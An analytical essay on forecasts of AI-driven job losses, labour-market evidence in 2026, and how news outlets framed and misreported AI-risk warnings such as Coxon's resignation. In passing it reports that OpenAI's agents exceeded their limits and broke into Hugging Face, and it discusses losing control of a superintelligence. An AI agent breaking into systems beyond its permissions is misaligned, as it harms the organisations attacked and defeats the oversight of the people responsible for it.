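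Amodei's two predictions, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level jobs and that unemployment could reach 10 to 20%, don't fit together very well. Early-career workers made up 7.4% of employment in a large sample of American payrolls, according to *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). If half of them lost their jobs for good, including cooks and electricians, unemployment would rise by 3.7 percentage points, to about 8%. For unemployment to reach 10 to 20%, AI would also have to displace many older workers, unless "entry-level" covers far more people than the young.

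### Four economists on what workers will do next

Daron Acemoglu, who blamed the Hugging Face break-in on crude training, has long expected AI to automate rather little. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) draws on estimates that AI could affect about 20% of the tasks in the American economy and that employers would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. That matches his remark in Transformer that AI would take over or heavily assist only around 5% of jobs in a decade. The 20% comes from a study of what language models could do in 2023, before companies sold agents that work for hours on their own, so it is probably too low by now. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘We are driving in the fog’* that Acemoglu has become more worried about near-term disruption.

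David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, worries more about what jobs will pay than about how many there will be. In a 2024 essay for the magazine Noema, he argued that AI could let people without elite training do some of the work of doctors and lawyers, much as nurse practitioners already diagnose illnesses and prescribe drugs. This would benefit the middle class more than it would benefit doctors and lawyers.

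Autor and Neil Thompson have also studied why the same technology can affect two similar jobs in opposite ways. Computers took over the simpler part of accounting clerks' work. The remaining work needed more skill, so pay rose and employers hired fewer clerks. For inventory clerks, computers took over the part that had needed skill. More people could do the job, so employment grew and pay fell. Neither change would show up in the unemployment rate.

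Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, argues that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most open to automation. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that her team found a stable labour market in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Her claim is about the present, and her evidence cannot show what a more capable AI would do.

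Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, who is on leave at Anthropic, thinks the historical pattern could break. A weaver who lost his job to a power loom could move to work that no machine could do. But a sufficiently capable AI would learn the new job faster than the worker could. Korinek told Transformer that this would leave "nothing to switch to". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, similarly describes such an AI as following workers into whatever jobs they seek.

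Korinek and Donghyun Suh presented a mathematical version of Korinek's argument in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They ranked tasks by complexity and assumed that machines master harder and harder ones. Wages can keep rising if there are always enough harder tasks left for people, but they collapse if human abilities have a ceiling and machines reach it.

The usual reply to Korinek is comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, computing power is limited, so it makes economic sense to use them where their lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. This is correct, but it guarantees only that people will have work. If an AI can do an hour's worth of bookkeeping for 50 cents, no employer will pay a person much more than that for the same work, and few people can live on 50 cents an hour. Korinek accepts that humans may keep an advantage in some niches,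 but at wages too low to live on.

In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (Berger, 2026), Guy Berger, a labour economist who expects unpleasant disruption but no lasting mass unemployment, asks where the extra output would go if AI made the economy grow very fast while millions had no income. Possible buyers include the owners of AI companies, governments, and the companies themselves, which could put the money into more data centres. These are all possible, but anyone who forecasts both a boom and mass unemployment should explain who would buy the output.

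### From lost jobs to unemployment

A small model shows how much depends on speed and on new work. Suppose employers displace a share *f* of workers each year, and each displaced worker takes *d* years on average to find another job. After *T* years, the added unemployment is

*f* × *d* × (1 − e^(−*T*/*d*))

where e is about 2.718. Unemployment in this model works like water in a leaking bath. Displaced workers flow in at a constant rate, and the more of them there are, the more find work each month. The level rises until as many people leave as arrive, which happens at *f* × *d*. The bracket gives how close to that level unemployment has come after *T* years.

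The same 10% of workers can therefore cause a nuisance or a severe crisis:

| 10% of workers displaced over | Average search: half a year | Average search: two years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 0.5 points | 2.0 points |
| Two years | 2.5 points | 6.3 points |

In the first case, employers displace 1% of workers a year and each search for a new job takes half a year, so displacement adds half a percentage point to unemployment. In the last case, employers displace 5% a year and each search takes two years, so the added unemployment rises toward 10 points. After two years it has reached about 6.3 points.

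In Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026), Briggs expects AI to displace 6 to 7% of workers over ten years and raise unemployment by 0.6 points. The formula gives the same increase if the average job search lasts about 11 months. Briggs adds that the impact would be "much larger" if the losses came early. By the formula, displacing the same workers in two years, with the same search time, would raise unemployment by about 2.7 points.

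Amodei's forecast would require far more extreme numbers. Even if displaced workers took two years to find new jobs, which is already a long search, employers would have to displace about 16% of all workers to raise unemployment from 4% to 10% in five years, and about 44% to raise it to 20%.

In Korinek's scenario, displaced workers never find another job. As *d* grows without limit, the formula becomes *f* × *T*, so displacing 10% of workers raises unemployment by 10 percentage points. He and Goldman could agree exactly on how many jobs AI will eliminate and still disagree about whether the people who lose them will be out of work for a few months or permanently.

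Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026) describes a scenario between these forecasts, by the economists Doug Elmendorf, Karen Dynan and Louise Sheiner. In it, AI keeps 3 million Americans, about 2% of the labour force, out of work at any given time. If each took a year to find a new job, about 3 million people would lose their jobs to AI every year. By comparison, competition from Chinese imports eliminated an estimated 1.5 to 2 million US jobs in total between 2000 and 2007, and it devastated many factory towns.

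The model leaves out a good deal, and most of the omissions make its results too optimistic. It assumes that layoffs are spread evenly over time, but Briggs finds that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Displacing one in 11 workers over ten years, with an 11-month job search, would add about 0.8 points. If half of them lost their jobs in a single bad year, the figure would be about 2.8 points, not counting anyone the recession itself put out of work.

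The search time would also grow. When thousands of accountants look for work in the same month, each of them takes longer to find it, and people who have been out of work for a year often have a harder time than people who lost their jobs last week. Those who give up looking drop out of the official unemployment rate, and those who settle for half their old salary count as employed.

However, the model also leaves out customers. Cheaper services can lead them to buy more, which creates jobs, but people who lose their wages buy less. Whether the two effects cancel out depends on how prices, pay and taxes change, which can't be worked out from the model's three variables.

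### The American labour market in 2026

The best-known evidence that AI is already causing job losses comes from a Stanford paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month up to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and compares people of the same age across the groups.

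Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, while in the three least exposed groups it had grown by about 10%. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the least exposed groups, so it doesn't mean that one in five exposed jobs was lost. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

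The gap came mainly from companies hiring fewer young people rather than from dismissals. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, with no such decline where they use it as an aid. The gap had been 15% a year earlier on the same measure. Comparisons with the 13% in older news reports exaggerate the growth because that figure was calculated differently.

Critics have offered other causes. Fortune (2026) lists interest rates, which Google's economists blamed, along with overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic and remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they controlled for interest rates and remote work or left out technology firms, and that it kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

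In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge the remaining problems with their evidence. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the effect is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. AI is therefore a plausible partial cause, but nobody has shown how much of the gap it explains.

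Studies of the whole economy find almost no effect of AI on jobs. Yale's October 2026 update again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Gimbel's team also tracks how long people from exposed occupations stay unemployed, which is close to the *d* in the formula. Clubic's *L'IA n'a pas détruit le marché du travail* reports that this measure had not changed. A Russian summary, *ИИ пока не изменил рынок труда США* (2026), adds the researchers' warning that 33 months is a short time to judge such a large change, since computers and the internet took years to alter how people worked.

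Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026) finds a small effect on American jobs. Elsie Peng estimates that AI reduced job growth by about 16,000 a month over the previous year and raised unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. She thinks the true effect was probably smaller because her method misses some of the jobs AI creates.

These results are compatible, because AI could be a serious problem for graduates who want to write software without having a noticeable effect on the economy. A tenth of a point is too small to stand out in national statistics that move for many other reasons. The Stanford result is too, because young workers hold 7.4% of the jobs in the sample, and even an 11% fall for all of them would be about 0.8% of employment.

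Studies of particular groups have found mixed results. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* reports a Federal Reserve Board study that found about 500,000 fewer programming jobs than expected over three years, although the researchers warn against reading this as a count of lost positions. Another study found that the slump for programmers and writers began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. By contrast, Semafor's *Debatable* cites a finding by Ramp, a corporate card company, that firms increased their workforce by 10.2% in the two years after adopting AI. But growing firms have more money to spend on new software, so this doesn't show that AI made them grow.

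Employers' announcements are even weaker evidence. In 2025, American companies announced 1.2 million job cuts and named AI as a reason for about 55,000 of them, or 4.5%, according to Clubic. That figure may be too high, because managers who hired too many people in 2021 look better if they blame technology, a practice critics call AI-washing. It may also be too low, because a company that stops recruiting graduates has no layoffs to announce.

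Experts have no agreed way to decide which jobs are exposed to AI. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures and found that they differed most on the occupations people most often call endangered, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. Some measures record what workers use chatbots for, while others estimate what AI could do in theory, and the theoretical measures give higher estimates.

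### What the executives say now

In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, published an account of the company's research that sounded very different from its chief executive's statements. He wrote that he saw no significant impact of AI on the American labour market, and that unemployment had not risen faster among people whose tasks Claude often automates than among others. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his explanation that AI's abilities are "stubbornly jagged". Claude handles some of the tasks in many occupations but not all the tasks in any of them, so somebody still has to direct it and catch its mistakes.

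The headline goes too far. McCrory described the present and added that he did not expect AI to have raised unemployment noticeably a year later. Amodei gave his forecast up to five years to come true, until May 2030. Only its fastest version, in which unemployment reached 10% within about a year, has failed.

Amodei has changed his account several times. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he compared automation to the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient use of coal led people to burn more of it. If AI does 90% of a job, he said, people will spend all their time on the other 10% and become ten times as productive. In June he suggested that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" after all.

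The May version of the argument assumes that customers will buy much more. If ten workers each become ten times as productive, their employer needs all ten only if it can sell ten times as much. If sales only triple, it needs three. Demand for software might grow tenfold when the price collapses, but demand for tax returns almost certainly won't. The argument also assumes that AI will remain unable to do the last 10% of the work, and Amodei expects AI to keep improving.

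Altman has moved further in the same direction. In 2023 he said that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop". In February 2026 he acknowledged that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, and in July he said he was "pretty sure" that AI had created more jobs than it had destroyed so far. Huang, who never shared the alarm, in May called the story that AI was already causing layoffs "too lazy", according to Financial Express. He asked how AI could explain layoffs from two years earlier if it had become useful only in the past six months.

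Executives may have become more optimistic because the predicted losses did not appear, or because alarming forecasts had made their products unpopular. If the second explanation is right, their optimism gives listeners little reason to change their minds. Altman's claim about the past is compatible with his earlier claim about the future. Neither man has published the calculation behind his forecasts.

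Goldman Sachs has moved slightly the other way. Its central estimate of the share of workers displaced rose from 6 or 7% to about 9%. According to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the bank now considers the layoffs delayed and expects companies to hire and dismiss few people for one more year. Its outlook is still very far from Amodei's. Jan Hatzius, the bank's chief economist, guesses that unemployment in ten years will not be very different from 4.1%.

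### A letter that opponents could sign

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published an 88-word statement titled "We Must Act Now". Within two days it had nearly 2,000 signatories. The signatories say that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They name "large-scale job displacement" as a risk and higher living standards as an opportunity. They conclude that economists, politicians and technology leaders must act now to understand the change and steer AI "in a direction that complements humans".

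The four organisers were Brynjolfsson, Korinek, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto and Tom Cunningham of METR. Acemoglu and Autor both signed. MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced the signatures of the Center's co-directors, including Autor. Other signatories included Paul Krugman on the left, Niall Ferguson on the right, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar.

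The signatories could agree because the statement commits them to little. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) calls it "tight and vague". Someone who thinks a transformation on that scale has a 5% chance and someone who thinks it has a 90% chance can both sign a sentence that says it "could" happen. The statement contains no policy that either would have to defend, and no timeframe except the ten years.

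Their separate comments show that they still disagree widely. Korinek, in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), argues that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. Acemoglu wants developers to change direction because he regards the pursuit of AGI as "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". Clark's company is spending heavily to build very capable general AI. Bengio, who also signed, asks for "collective, democratic choices" in place of market forces, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

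Complementing humans means incompatible things to different people. To Acemoglu, it means building tools that make nurses and electricians better at their jobs, and giving up on machines that replace those workers. An AI company can take it to allow building AGI and sharing the proceeds.

John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution thought the whole exercise absurd. He asked how policymakers could act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad nobody had steered the development of the steam engine, and he blamed those who steered nuclear power for destroying it.

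This objection is strong against steering the technology but weak against preparing for its effects. A government would know very little when it chose a direction for AI development, and forcing the wrong one could do lasting damage. But wage insurance, which pays laid-off workers part of the difference between their old and new wages, costs little if the layoffs never come. Elmendorf, who has considered such a scheme, compares preparation to buying insurance for oneself. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* likewise argues that uncertainty about the scale of job losses does not excuse failing to help workers now.

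The signatures are good evidence that many leading economists don't rule out an enormous upheaval, but no evidence that they expect one.

### What low unemployment can and can't test

People who say that superintelligence could end humanity and people who expect unemployment to rise by half a point are usually talking about different kinds of AI, even though they may seem to contradict each other. By definition, a superintelligence could do nearly all intellectual work better than people. Goldman's economists forecast the effects of a technology that can automate a quarter of working hours. They set aside the case in which human input becomes redundant, so their forecast does not cover the effect of superintelligence on unemployment.

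Gina Raimondo, the former commerce secretary, says in Semafor that every general-purpose technology has eventually increased jobs and wages, and that she knows of nothing about AI that would make it different. Korinek would answer that AI might be able to do the new jobs too. Raimondo's history is sound, but it includes no machine that could do that, so we can't use it to decide which of them is right.

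The claims also differ in timing. An office worker can lose her job to AI only after her employer adopts it, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone needing to adopt them first. American unemployment was 4.1% in the month of the break-in.

People who expect AI to take almost every job may still expect a delay. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, thinks systems could match leading experts in most fields by about the end of 2027 and that nearly everyone may eventually be unable to find work. But he told Palisade Research that factories, transport and personal services would need robots and new buildings before that happened, according to Kiến Thức's *Nhà nghiên cứu Anthropic cảnh báo AI có thể xóa sổ việc*. If he is right, superintelligence could arrive while most people still have jobs.

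Under Bayes' rule, the same unemployment figures can change someone's estimate for one claim and not for another. Suppose someone gives Amodei's unemployment forecast a 30% chance of being right. She thinks the chance of seeing no sharp rise by late 2026 is 50% if the forecast is right and 90% if it is wrong. If there is no sharp rise, she should lower her estimate from 30% to about 19%. Suppose she also gives a 30% chance to the claim that companies will lose control of a superintelligence by 2040. If she thinks a calm labour market in 2026 is equally likely whether or not that claim is true, she should leave that estimate at 30%.

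The two claims aren't entirely separate, because both assume that AI will improve quickly. Whether low unemployment is evidence against imminent superintelligence depends on why it is low. McCrory's explanation is partly about ability, since AI still can't do whole jobs. If that remained true for many years while companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on better models, it would be a reason to doubt that superintelligence was close. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School puts more weight on adoption. He says that only about a third of firms' AI experiments succeed, perhaps because of faulty data or untrained staff. Failures with those causes wouldn't show that the models lack ability.

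| Claim | What low unemployment in late 2026 adds |
|---|---|
| AI has already caused mass unemployment | Strong evidence against it |
| Unemployment will reach 10 to 20% by May 2030 | Some evidence against it, and more with each quiet year |
| People will always find new work | Weak support, because AI cannot yet do most jobs from start to finish |
| People could lose control of a superintelligence | Very little, unless AI's abilities have stalled |
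| Companies make the decisions and workers bear the cost | Almost nothing |

The last claim comes mostly from critics of present harms, whose concern is who decides how companies use AI and who bears the consequences when it goes wrong. A full-time job doesn't protect anyone from a biased promotion system or from software that counts every keystroke. Statisticians also count people as employed when their work is badly paid or disturbing. In 2023 Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could make its chatbot less toxic.

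The question of who loses out would also remain in an enormous boom. Truthdig describes the most extreme of three scenarios that Anthropic published before its share sale. In it, the economy grows by 15% a year, nearly one in five knowledge workers is out of a job by 2030, and workers' share of national income drops from 60% to 45%. If growth stayed at 15% for four years, the economy would be about 75% larger, and total pay would be 31% higher despite the smaller share. An economist and a laid-off paralegal could agree on these figures and still disagree about whether the outcome was a success or a disaster.

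Amodei has raised a question close to the critics' own. He told Axios that democracy depends on the leverage ordinary people have because the economy needs their work, and he suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue from each use of a model, with the proceeds going to the public. Sanders wants the public to own part of the companies, which could give voters some say in what they build. Under a tax, Anthropic's owners would still decide what the company builds.

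## How news coverage selects and simplifies the dispute

Most people learn about these arguments from the news, and a reporter with 600 words has to leave out nearly all of them. Framing means selecting some aspects of an issue to make a particular problem, cause or remedy stand out. One report on the Hugging Face break-in might open with the AI agents that exceeded their limits, and another with the managers who ignored the alarms. Both reports could be entirely true, but readers of the first would probably wonder whether people can control AI, and readers of the second whether OpenAI should pay a fine.

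False balance is the more specific fault of presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion is not evenly divided. The standard example comes from reporting on climate change.

### The comparison with climate change

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, examined how the Los Angeles Times, the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. They coded how a random sample of 636 articles, drawn from about 3,500, treated the human contribution to warming. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contributed to warming and the view that natural fluctuations could explain it. Another 35% reported both views but stressed the human contribution. Since most climate scientists agreed that people were contributing, the equal treatment misled readers. ScienceBlog quotes Maxwell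 Boykoff as saying that the newspapers had "significantly downplayed" scientific understanding.

This method needs a separate measure of expert opinion to compare coverage with, and climate research had one. The Boykoffs used the reports of the United Nations' climate panel. Later in 2004, the historian Naomi Oreskes checked the abstracts of 928 scientific papers on climate change and found none that disputed the human contribution.

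Researchers' opinions on the risk of AI catastrophe vary widely. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, about half the researchers put the risk below 10%, and about a quarter put it at 25% or more. A reporter who quotes one worried researcher and one calm one is therefore not creating false balance.

A report that pairs Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain of disaster, with Huang, who dismisses it, can still misrepresent the range of opinion because it leaves out the many researchers who put the chance at 5%, 10% or 20%. Climate coverage distorted opinion differently, by making a small minority look like half the experts.

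On narrower questions, false balance in the original sense is possible. Buolamwini and Gebru measured how often commercial programs misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women. A journalist who gave a company's unsupported denial the same weight as that measurement would repeat the mistake made in climate coverage.

On his blog Inkstain (2008), the science journalist John Fleck accepted that the Boykoffs had found a real problem in how reporters described the science. But he objected that they had confused scientific findings with policy by also treating "mandatory and immediate action" as something scientists agreed on. Likewise, even if every AI researcher put the risk at exactly 5%, that would not settle whether a government should pause development, so reporters have good reason to quote both supporters and opponents of a pause.

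### How much coverage is about catastrophe?

The largest recent counts of news coverage do not support the idea that talk of superintelligence dominates the news, though people who dislike such talk sometimes say it does. The counts end too early to settle the question.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find articles that reported a negative effect of AI and to sort those effects into categories. Their *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) looks more closely at six countries over the same period, using a different set of categories. In both studies, an article could count towards several categories.

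| | 27 countries | Six countries |
|---|---|---|
| News outlets | 157 | 105 |
| Articles that report a harm | 16,312 | 12,385 |
| Existential risk | 7.2% | No separate category |
| Jobs and the economy | 25.3% | 37.3% in the US, including environmental harm |
| Deception and other misuse | 18.5% | 31.1% in the US, including cyberattacks |
| Discrimination | 13.0% | 20.2% in the US, including toxic content |

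In the larger study, economic harms appeared more than three times as often as existential ones. Privacy, at 13.6% of the articles, also appeared much more often than existential risk. Environmental damage appeared less often than existential risk, in only 1.9% of the articles.

Allaham and colleagues compared GPT-4o's sorting with 1,060 harms that two of them had coded by hand, and found that it had put 14.6% in a plainly wrong category. They kept only the categories in which it had found at least 70% of the relevant cases. If it missed 30% of the articles about existential risk and wrongly included no others, the true share would be about 10%, still far from dominating the news.

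Other limits are harder to correct for. The researchers could read only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, because many of the rest were behind paywalls or had disappeared. Their method also gives a passing mention the same weight as a front-page investigation, so existential risk may have been covered more prominently than its share suggests. The period they studied ends almost two years before Coxon's resignation. The claim that catastrophe dominated coverage therefore looks wrong for 2022 to 2024, but these counts can't be used to test it for the autumn of 2026.

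The trend may still be upward. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people talk about AI, cites Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz's analysis of 30 years of New York Times coverage. They found growing concern about losing control of AI and growing hope for its use in areas such as healthcare.

Categories can also hide what an article is about. In the six-country study, extinction belongs to a category called "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which also covers ordinary faults. Right-wing American outlets' stories in this category were about AI that might destroy humankind, while left-wing outlets' stories were about chatbots whose safeguards break easily. Both groups also covered discrimination. Coverage on the right included Google's Gemini drawing America's founding fathers as people of colour. Coverage on the left included Porcha Woodruff, whom police wrongly arrested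 for carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, after a facial recognition program had flagged her. A reader of either could conclude that biased AI is a serious problem without learning about the kind of bias the other side reported.

Neither study recorded whom the journalists quoted, but an older one did. In 2018 J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the Reuters Institute in Oxford analysed 760 articles from six British outlets and found that a third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities. The study predates ChatGPT, so the proportions may well have changed.

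### From Coxon's post to the headlines

One story shows how details get lost. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes most of what the two men posted in September 2026. Coxon claimed that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He also said he was optimistic about coordination between companies, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities.

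Hubinger agreed that AI could kill all humans and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried instead about a superintelligence produced by AI that improves itself.

Three outlets shortened this and each made a different mistake. One misreported who held the belief, another misreported how likely they thought the disaster was, and the third misreported which AI systems they meant.

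Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* quotes Coxon in its headline as saying that "AI could kill us all by end of decade". He had been describing what AI's builders believe. He may well share their view, and the article quotes his full sentence, but anyone who read only the headline would have taken the statement as his own prediction, not as a claim about what a whole profession believes. The article also says Anthropic wants to be first to build an "uncontrollable" system. Coxon had written that the company felt obliged to build it first because it trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

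Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* kept Coxon's sentence intact and included Hubinger's point about present models. But it reported that Hubinger thought the chance was "under 10%", turning a minimum into a maximum, probably because someone misread the ">" sign. The report also added useful context, such as earlier resignations over safety and Coxon's relatively junior position.

In The Next Web, Stanciuc reported the number correctly but left out Hubinger's statement that present models pose little risk. He also omitted Coxon's line about the end of the decade and Coxon's optimism about coordination, and he called Hubinger, who leads a research team, a "serving executive". He added that such probabilities "are not measurements", a caution neither man had offered.

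Other outlets changed the strength of the claim. Fortune (2026) and PBS both carried a report saying that *some* people working on AI believe it could "threaten human life". This is probably closer to what surveys of researchers show, but it is much milder than what Coxon wrote. The computer scientist and author Cal Newport made the claim stronger with the headline *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hubinger had given an estimate and had not threatened anyone, though one can argue that building something with a 10% chance of killing everyone amounts to a threat.

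Coxon himself drew the missing distinction in interviews. He told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", but the extinction line was "the one that traveled", according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

### What 10% sounds like outside a laboratory

Readers can misunderstand a number even when a journalist copies it correctly. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but sounds like an aircraft safety warning to people outside. The article asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe.

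Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that superintelligence will be fairly easy to control, with a 1% risk of disaster, and a 20% chance that it will be very hard to control, with a 46% risk. Her overall estimate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 46%, or 10%. One important discovery could move it to nearly 1% or nearly 46%. An aircraft engineer's estimate of 10%, by contrast, would come from tests and past failures, and another month of testing would probably not change it much.

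But the public's alarm is partly reasonable. No regulator would let Boeing carry passengers on a plane with an estimated 10% chance of crashing just because the estimate mostly reflected ignorance. Uncertainty about the AI figure is a good reason to fund more research and not to report the figure as a scientific finding, but it doesn't make the risk more acceptable to the people exposed to it.

The numbers in such lists are also hard to compare, because people mean different things by "doom". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives 99.99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% for Musk and 10 to 25% for Amodei. It notes that some people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Amodei's 25% was the chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean that everyone dies. Hinton, whose own figure is in the list,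 told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

The same article begins by saying that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity. That is true of Hubinger's estimate, but it would also be true of a one-in-a-billion chance. Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*, a Wall Street Journal explainer, gives his estimate as "over 10%". Within a few days, readers could find Hubinger's figure reported as over 10%, under 10% and more than zero.

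### Why this warning spread

Earlier resignations from AI companies over safety drew far less attention. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the view counts on X. Jan Leike's post drew 6.1 million views when he left OpenAI in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma's reached about 1 million in two days when he left Anthropic in February 2026. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days.

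Lichtenberg offers several explanations. Hubinger and two other safety researchers at Anthropic backed Coxon in public, and politicians from both parties reacted within about 48 hours. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". The public had also become more negative about AI. Opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and in a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey 64% of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing.

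It may also have helped that Coxon had given up his shares. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

There are too few posts to tell how much each factor contributed. The explanation about data centres has a particular problem, because Sharma resigned in the same month that opinion began to turn but got about a hundredth of the attention.

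The wording probably mattered more than Lichtenberg allows. He calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but Leike's best-known complaint was that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sharma warned that "the world is in peril". Unlike those phrases, Coxon's specifies who will die and when. Coxon could also point to a real incident, the Hugging Face break-in.

Lichtenberg's last explanation is an availability cascade, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People who keep hearing a claim find it more believable and repeat it, so others hear it more often. Lichtenberg notes that this can happen as easily to a true claim as to a false one, so the 100 million views are no evidence that Coxon is right. X also counts a view each time it displays a post, so the post had fewer than 100 million readers.

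### Who counts as a doomer?

That month, AFP, NPR and the New York Times each published a guide to the camps. The Standard ran AFP's guide as *Doomers and boosters*, and Africanews (2026) ran it with the camps labelled "The doomers", "Build, build, build" and "Proceeding with caution". Texas Public Radio carried NPR's guide, and Business Standard carried the Times's.

AFP, NPR and the New York Times classify Amodei differently. AFP presents him as the leading doomer inside the industry, NPR lists him under effective altruists, and the New York Times puts him among executives who want to "slow down". In their guides, AFP sorts people mostly by what they fear, NPR by the movement they belong to, and the New York Times by what they want done. "Slow down" describes Amodei's proposal best. "Doomer" fits him poorly because he thinks disaster is avoidable and runs a company that builds the technology.

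AFP places Altman in its cautious middle, while the New York Times puts him and Musk in a group called "shifted". AFP mentions Musk only among the doomers, as an early backer of OpenAI and a signatory of the 2023 pause letter, and doesn't say that he now runs an AI company. LeCun appears under "Build, build, build" because he dismisses existential danger, but readers don't learn that he thinks the industry is building the wrong kind of system.

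NPR's guide applies its definitions inconsistently. It describes effective altruists as mostly providing money for safety work, and "safetyists" as doing the research and campaigning for regulation. By those definitions Yudkowsky is a safetyist, but the guide lists him among the effective altruists.

The most serious omission is in AFP's guide, which leaves out Gebru, Bender and everyone else whose main concern is present harms. Its readers could easily conclude that the whole dispute is between people who fear AI and people who want to build it. NPR includes both the AI ethics camp and the normal technology view, and says that the debate is not a simple clash between two sides.

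The names are also loaded. TechTarget reports that "doomer" is more often an insult than a name people choose, and quotes a source who had never heard anyone in AI safety call themselves one. Supporters of "effective accelerationism" coined that name themselves. A guide that sets doomers against accelerationists therefore uses a self-chosen name for only one camp and adopts its opponents' term for the other.

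In five minutes, these guides can still teach a newcomer roughly what Sacks and Yudkowsky each want, and why Bannon and Sanders shared a stage. They mainly leave out the reasoning. A single label covers a person's views on how capable AI will become, whether people can control it and what governments should do, although people combine these views in many ways. Labels also go out of date. NPR counts Greg Brockman among the significant figures of the "tech right", but he has since joined Altman in calling for limits on superintelligence.

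One remedy is to label claims instead of people. In *VET*, Morris (2026) proposes sorting statements about AI by their valence (whether they present AI as good or bad), the effectiveness they attribute to AI, and the trajectory they predict for it. Hinton and Bender could both be called critics for their negative statements about AI, but this scheme would distinguish his description of a technology that works alarmingly well from her description of one that works much worse than its sellers claim.

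Reporters sometimes learn the labels for the camps from people with a stake in the dispute. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* began as a talk he wrote for incoming AI journalists. He discloses that his employer, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, gets money from Coefficient Giving, which he calls "a major player in this story". This funding doesn't make his guide wrong.

### Journalists' own reasons

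Stanciuc writes that Hubinger's number was newsworthy because Hubinger, who is paid to work on the problem, was willing to say it in public under his own name, not because it was correct. This is a sensible rule for choosing news, but it favours surprising statements by insiders over better evidence from people with nothing surprising to admit.

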